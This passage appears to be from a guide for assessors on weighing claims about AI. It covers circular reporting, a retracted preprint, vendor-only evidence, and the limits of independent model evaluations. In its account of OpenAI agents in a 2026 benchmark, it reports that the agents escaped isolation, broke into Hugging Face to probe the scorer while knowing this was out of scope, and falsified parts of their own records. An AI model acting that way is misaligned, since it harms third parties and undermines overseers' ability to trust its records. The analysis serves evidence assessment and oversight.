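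This is circular reporting, because five articles on five websites all repeat one calculation. They add nothing to its credibility, even though they look like broad agreement. Sivesind told readers that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data", which sounds as if someone had checked it. Rosenquist (2025) wrote one blog post about the paper, and a second website republished it, which also adds to the apparent support. The reporting would become fully circular if a revised version of the paper cited some of these articles as evidence that AI ransomware is common.

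The corrections did not spread as well as the claim. Expedient's post is dated 6 November, a week after Gooding's article. TechRadar reported the withdrawal in a new story, so someone who finds the old story through a search engine may never see the new one.

### A paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a graduate student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". He reported that scientists at a large materials laboratory discovered significantly more materials after the laboratory introduced an AI tool. Futurism lists The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic among the outlets that covered the paper. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, championed it.

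On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data in Toner-Rodgers's paper. MIT had reviewed the paper confidentially after receiving allegations about it, according to MIT Economics' *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). MIT asked the preprint server to withdraw the paper and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. MIT did not publicly explain what was wrong with the data.

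In January 2025, The Atlantic had released *The Scientist vs. the Machine*, a podcast episode about the paper. It later put an editor's note at the top of the episode's description. The note reports MIT's statement and explains that the server removed the paper over "concerns about the validity of the data" and incomplete ethics requirements. This is a much better correction than MIT Sloan's because it names the paper and gives the reason for its removal. Podcast directories also copy the description, so the note can reach listeners who never visit The Atlantic's website.

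The paper probably reached government as well. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report on generative AI and work among its documents on the case. The service, which advises the US Congress, published the report on 27 March 2025, seven weeks before MIT's announcement, so anyone who saved a copy that spring and relied on it later would have had no warning about the paper.

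Adding up the numbers would not have exposed this problem, as it did with the ransomware figure. An assessor who went back to the original would have found a complete paper with a method and results, but she would have had to ask whether anyone besides the author had seen the data, because the paper didn't say. Praise from eminent economists could easily be mistaken for a second source, but if they knew only what Toner-Rodgers had told them, they were repeating his claims. Until someone else had examined the data, the safest description of the evidence was "one unreviewed preprint".

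MIT's statement isn't evidence that AI fails to help scientists either. An assessor who became more optimistic because of the paper should return to the view she held before reading it, not to a more pessimistic one.

### Anthropic's espionage report

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), though nobody has shown that its claims are wrong. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, using its model Claude for espionage that September. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic said the attack happened "without substantial human intervention".

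Security researchers wanted more detail. In CyberScoop, Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders recognise an attack on their own networks. He also thought the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted in The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media observed that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that China sponsored the group without explaining why, and that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly confirmed the sponsorship.

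Anthropic was not equally well placed to know each part of its account.

| Part of the claim | How Anthropic could know | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used Claude to attack other organisations | Its own logs | Nobody without access to the logs, except perhaps the attackers |
| Claude did most of the work | Its logs, plus a decision about what counts as work | An outsider with access to the logs |
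| The group broke into a handful of targets | Partly from its logs | The targets |
| China sponsored the group | Inference | Intelligence agencies, or security companies that recognise the traces |

The claim about autonomy is the hardest to interpret. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about it, and even an accurate 90% could mislead. For example, a person might make ten decisions, such as which company to attack and when to steal the files, while the model carries out 90 routine steps in between. The model would then have done 90% of the steps in an attack that a person ran.

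SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. This may mean that defences worked or that the AI-driven method had serious limits, but the number of break-ins alone isn't enough to tell which.

Anthropic did itself some harm by admitting that spies had used its product, but it also gained publicity for the model's power and for its own security team. The admission is therefore at best a partial statement against interest. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has 34 reports on the incident, including Ars Technica's. Those that describe the attack presumably all depend on Anthropic's account. In September 2026, Anthropic published another report on misuse, covering dozens of groups. It gives outsiders more material for judging the company's record, but it can't independently confirm the first report because it comes from the same company. Independent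 confirmation could come from one of the targets or from a government with its own evidence.

### Who found the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 software agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent found a string of short DNA repeats beside a gene for this enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

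Anthropic called the system ART and described it in a preprint. The company acknowledged that it did not know what ART does, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary". Shares in companies that develop gene-editing technology still fell shortly after the announcement.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had not published its findings but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what his group shared. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes an email to CNN in which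 he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding".

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the company also acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed only that the pattern of repeats beside the enzyme was new, but Mestre says his group found that pattern more than a year earlier.

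Both sides could be right about the facts. Anthropic could have meant "new" in the sense that nobody had published the finding, while Mestre could reasonably count it as known because his group already had it. NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. The dispute is mainly about credit and does little to undermine the biological finding. If two groups found the same repeats independently, the pattern is more likely to be real.

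Credit matters to an assessor who wants to cite ART as evidence of what AI can do. If Claude had learned about the repeats from Mestre's drafts, its agents would not have discovered them independently. Dated manuscripts from Copenhagen could establish when his group knew. Anthropic's training records and full prompts would help show whether Claude had a hint, but The Irish Times notes that the company did not describe the precise prompts. Until someone examines that evidence, an assessor could write, "Anthropic reported that Claude agents identified an enzyme system not previously described in print. A Copenhagen researcher says his group had already found it."

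### Tracing a repeated claim

An assessor who keeps meeting the same striking number can trace it in four steps.

1. Go back to the first statement. She follows the citations until she reaches someone who gives no earlier source, reads how they got the number, and checks whether they have since corrected or withdrawn it.
2. Count independent origins, not articles. Two sources are independent if each would have reached its conclusion had the other never existed.
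3. Name the speaker in the sentence. "Safe Security and MIT researchers estimated" tells a minister more than "studies show", and a footnote is too easy to skip.
4. Drop the claim if no origin turns up.

The first step is quick for the ransomware figure, because Rosenquist's post links directly to the paper and a reader can see from its tables within minutes that the total is suspect. At the second step, none of the articles in the chain is independent, because none of their writers had counted any attacks. The paper is therefore the only source, and since its authors are revising it, the assessor should leave the figure out.

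When a source has been withdrawn, researchers who look for it later may be tempted to cite the articles about it that are still available. The IPCC cited WWF for the glacier date without tracing it any further, which misled readers.

Tracing a claim to its original source also shows what was measured. Gooding describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. A vendor's survey can be decent evidence of what people worry about, but it is very weak evidence of how often those attacks happen, particularly if respondents have read that 80% of attacks use AI.

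The fourth step will sometimes remove a true claim. This usually does little harm, because an important fact tends to leave other evidence that the assessor can look for. If the belief itself affects policy, she can still report that it is widespread and that she found no source for it. Tracing takes time, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would change a conclusion if they were false.

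### When the vendor is the only witness

Some events happen entirely inside a company's own systems. Only Anthropic could see how GTG-1002's accounts used Claude, and only Anthropic knows what it trained Claude on. An assessor who refused all testimony from companies about their own systems would have to ignore some of the earliest evidence of misuse.

Ransomware is different, because victims, investigators, insurers and the police all see parts of an attack. An assessor therefore had no need to rely on Safe Security. If someone could have observed an event without the company's permission, the assessor should look for that person's account first.

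When a vendor is the only source for a claim, the assessor should name the vendor at the start of the sentence and use a verb such as "reported", because "found" or "showed" would suggest that she had confirmed the claim herself. She should separate what the company saw from what it inferred, and state what outsiders could not check. A single vendor's account can show that something has probably happened at least once, but it can't show how common it is, because the company sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish.

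For the espionage case, she might write, "Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. It believes China sponsored the attackers, but it did not publish the basis for that view or the technical traces that would let others check it."

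## What independent checking adds

Anthropic's logs would settle many of the doubts about the espionage campaign, but only people Anthropic approves can read them. AI companies have begun to give some outsiders access. METR and two government institutes test models before release, and in the summer of 2026 three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying an attack by the company's own agents. An assessor who reads "independent evaluation" still has to find out what the outsiders did, because the errors they could find depend on what they checked.

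### Five kinds of check

| Check | What the checker needs | Errors she can find | Errors she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's report | The report | Missing settings, bad arithmetic, conclusions that go beyond the results | Invented or selected results |
| Re-score the outputs | The model's saved answers | Marking mistakes, cheating, a score that counts several attempts as one | Answers the developer did not hand over |
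| Re-run the test | The model, the questions and the harness | Lucky runs, undisclosed settings, dropped tasks | Faulty or leaked questions |
| Run a different test | The model | Leaked questions, a skill that doesn't carry over to new tasks | Whether the developer reported its own test correctly |
| Inspect internal records | Logs, messages and staff | Unpublished runs, ignored warnings, disagreement among staff | Whatever nobody logged or the company did not show her |

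With only Halden's system card, a careful reader can ask why there is no first-attempt score. If Halden shares the 1,000 attempts behind the 62%, she can calculate the first-attempt score herself, which is 41%. She won't learn about the 12 dropped faults if their files are missing, but she probably will if she runs the whole benchmark. But chance alone could make the scores of two runs on 200 faults differ by as much as nine points, so a score of 55% on a re-run would not show that Halden had cheated.

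A re-run also can't show whether the faults were in the model's training data. To test that, the checker needs new faults, and she would have to give both sets to human programmers to find out whether the new ones are harder. She could learn about the earlier runs with a worse harness only from Halden's internal records.

The five checks therefore can't be ranked from weak to strong. An inspector who reads every log can miss a leaked benchmark that an outsider running a new test would expose. Reuel and colleagues found that most published results come from only one party, so no one else has reported even a re-run of those tests.

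An independent reviewer can find weaknesses in a risk argument by reading alone. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR reached that conclusion without running a new test of the model, though it did use non-public material from Anthropic. The objection is to Anthropic's argument, so an assessor can't cite it as a finding that the risk is high. The assessor also needs to give the review's date, because METR published an original and an updated version, and in the updated one it anticipates changes to Anthropic's public report.

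### The terms of access

METR is unusually open about the terms of its evaluations. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

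According to METR, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and not for conclusions it disliked, and the check did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

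A right to block publication matters even when nobody uses it, because readers see only the published evaluations and can't tell whether any were blocked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions that companies in its pilot risk assessment had a similar right, a "silent exit option". Suppose ten companies join, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw silently. Readers would see serious problems at one company in eight, when the true share was three in ten.

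METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies, that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim. Few evaluators admit this, but an assessor should probably assume that others who rely on invitations make similar compromises.

Payment is a smaller problem in METR's case. METR is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth.

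Access is harder to replace than money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Only three are labeled "No company involvement", and they all cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR can also test other companies' models after release without those companies' help, but then it lacks the raw reasoning and internal reports it had for Sol.

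The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has similar limits. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* dates the agreements to 5 May 2026. It adds that CAISI may test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Those versions are the right ones for testing what a model can do if misused.

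The testing is voluntary. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. An assessor can cite that number as evidence that CAISI tests models, but she needs a published result to cite what CAISI found.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also works with developers by consent. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, which aim to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* mentions that developers have given the institute "deep system access". A body that helps fix a product may reasonably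 tell the developer about a weakness long before it tells the public.

When AISI was starting its tests, the trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep its methods confidential so nobody could manipulate the results. The institute planned to publish selected findings and did not intend them as certificates of safety. Outsiders then have to take its work on trust, as they do with a private benchmark.

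A source descriptor can include all this. For Sol, it might read, "METR tested the final model without payment. OpenAI supplied the access, and the text needed OpenAI's approval."

### Why developers restrict access

Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model creates more possible ways to steal it. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but a developer could fairly cite the theft as evidence of the risk. METR has strict rules, published in February (METR 2026), that let researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to work on. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues who can catch an evaluator's mistake.

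Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators quote 30 excerpts from its agents' raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report, and had them paraphrase others.

Some records would help an attacker, as would some test questions. A transcript of a successful break-in may also name other companies whose weaknesses nobody has fixed yet.

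These are good reasons to keep details from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from an evaluator who has signed an agreement, and they don't justify a veto over conclusions. In the Hugging Face case, the two sides found a partial solution. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could state at the top of their report whether it had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they wrote that it had not. Such a statement doesn't guarantee that nothing of interest was removed, because in the earlier pilot METR let companies remove some interesting supporting detail without qualifying the statement.

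### The reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Many found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face's account of the break-in therefore originated separately from OpenAI's. No one can yet show that a separate account of this kind exists for the events in Anthropic's espionage report.

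Two more accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's, published as a technical report and a summary, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second was a single outside investigation, but it could be mistaken for two because METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, each put the report on their own websites. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was a Redwood employee on contract to METR. All three used the same data.

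| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in | Its own logs | Its agents' records | Records that OpenAI supplied |
| The agents' reasoning | Not in its logs | Yes | About 1,300 transcripts |
| The main model responsible | No | Yes, but restricted after the attack | Could not query it |
| Earlier incidents in training | No | Yes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control over publication | Its own | Its own | Subject to OpenAI's redactions |

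The accounts agree on the main events. Two OpenAI models took part, one of them an internal research model that did most of the damage, and the main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI calls the internal model "IM1" in its summary and Wijk and colleagues call it "HPIM", so a reader comparing the reports could easily mistake it for two models.

The accounts differ somewhat on why the agents carried out the attack. Fortune (2026), writing in July about Hugging Face's technical report, explained that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. Hugging Face could see what the agents did but had to infer what they were thinking. Wijk and colleagues analysed the agents' reasoning and reported that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked,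 because many already had answers and thought the scorer would reject those answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the search for solutions as a primary driver but also describes the worry about the scorer. That worry was unfounded because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer. Both reports include this detail, but only OpenAI could know it, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. OpenAI also used the outside investigation to write its own account.

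OpenAI is the only source for some important claims. Its technical report describes agents leaving messages for each other as early as May. According to OpenAI, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. These admissions embarrass the company, which makes them fairly credible, though they don't show that it disclosed everything. OpenAI also claims that its product safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This claim favours the company, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine safeguards, so an assessor should attribute it to OpenAI.

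OpenAI also had test results that nobody else could have compiled. The results identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had solved. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. This supports the view that hopeless tasks drove much of the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues independently noticed in the transcripts that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

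The outside investigation shows how much depends on who selects the records. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. On a second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested whether these were enough. They randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their files. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the activity.

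OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and probably matched another six to an agent. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages that can be matched could still be about 95%, but the improvement is large. The fuller files also showed that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which the investigators had not learned on their first two visits.

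At least 7% of the transcripts contained such falsified passages. The ones the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting its earlier records, but they could not rule it out. Inspectors of internal records usually worry that the company has edited them. Here they also had to worry about the agents under investigation, which had tried to edit the records.

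The investigators also could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that other analysis agents overlooked data or invented differences between datasets. They did not catch Sol lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their estimates of about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack are therefore rough.

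Wijk and colleagues worked by invitation, on seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States can investigate an air crash without the airline's consent and publish its own findings.

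An assessor could write, "Hugging Face and OpenAI both report that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Outside researchers, relying largely on AI to analyse records that OpenAI supplied, concluded that the agents knew the break-in was outside their task." The warnings in May and June would need a separate sentence with OpenAI as its subject.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Readers can check some evidence without trusting its supplier. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cautioned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

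A reader can run the Lean proofs on her own computer. If the software accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of who wrote the proof or what they stood to gain. Most of the usual reasons to trust a first-party result less therefore don't apply to these proofs. The other manuscripts are ordinary preprints, so an assessor needs a mathematician to check them.

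Machine-checking a proof does not establish that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, someone might claim to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number, the proof is trivial, because every such even number is 1 plus an odd number, and the software would accept it. Lean's standard library also defines a number divided by zero as zero, which can make a formula true where a mathematician would call it meaningless. Someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions and should check that the author has not assumed the hard part. This takes much less time than checking the whole proof.

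The software also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, or who proved it. An assessor probably cares less about the theorem than about the model, and a valid proof could have taken one attempt or ten thousand, with a great deal of human help or none. Solving 700 problems out of 1,000 attempted suggests a very different level of ability from solving 700 out of 100,000. Even when anyone can verify that the theorem is true, the claim that the model proved it unaided still rests on OpenAI's own account.

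### Promised and required checks

California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The 2025 versions of two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, covered certifiers and auditors. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct.

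Under a scheme like SB 813, an assessor could cite which body had certified a model and under what standard. Without the test results, she could not say how narrowly the model passed. The legal protection would also give developers a reason to choose a lenient certifier. A register like the one in AB 1405 would help her judge the auditor but would give her no evidence about the model.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR has already tried something similar. In March 2026 it published an account of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees tested Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. In October it published an account of a second exercise, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee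 spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring systems. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

Embedded evaluators could watch tests as they happen and count the runs that a company doesn't publish, which would address the selection problem directly. They have not yet reported, so an assessor can currently cite only the promise of their work. She will be able to cite their findings only if they are allowed to publish without the company's approval of their conclusions.

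The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An assessment can state that six companies agreed to outside audits. If a company later says it passed one, the assessor should ask to see the auditor's report and find out who paid for the audit and which of the five checks the auditor carried out.
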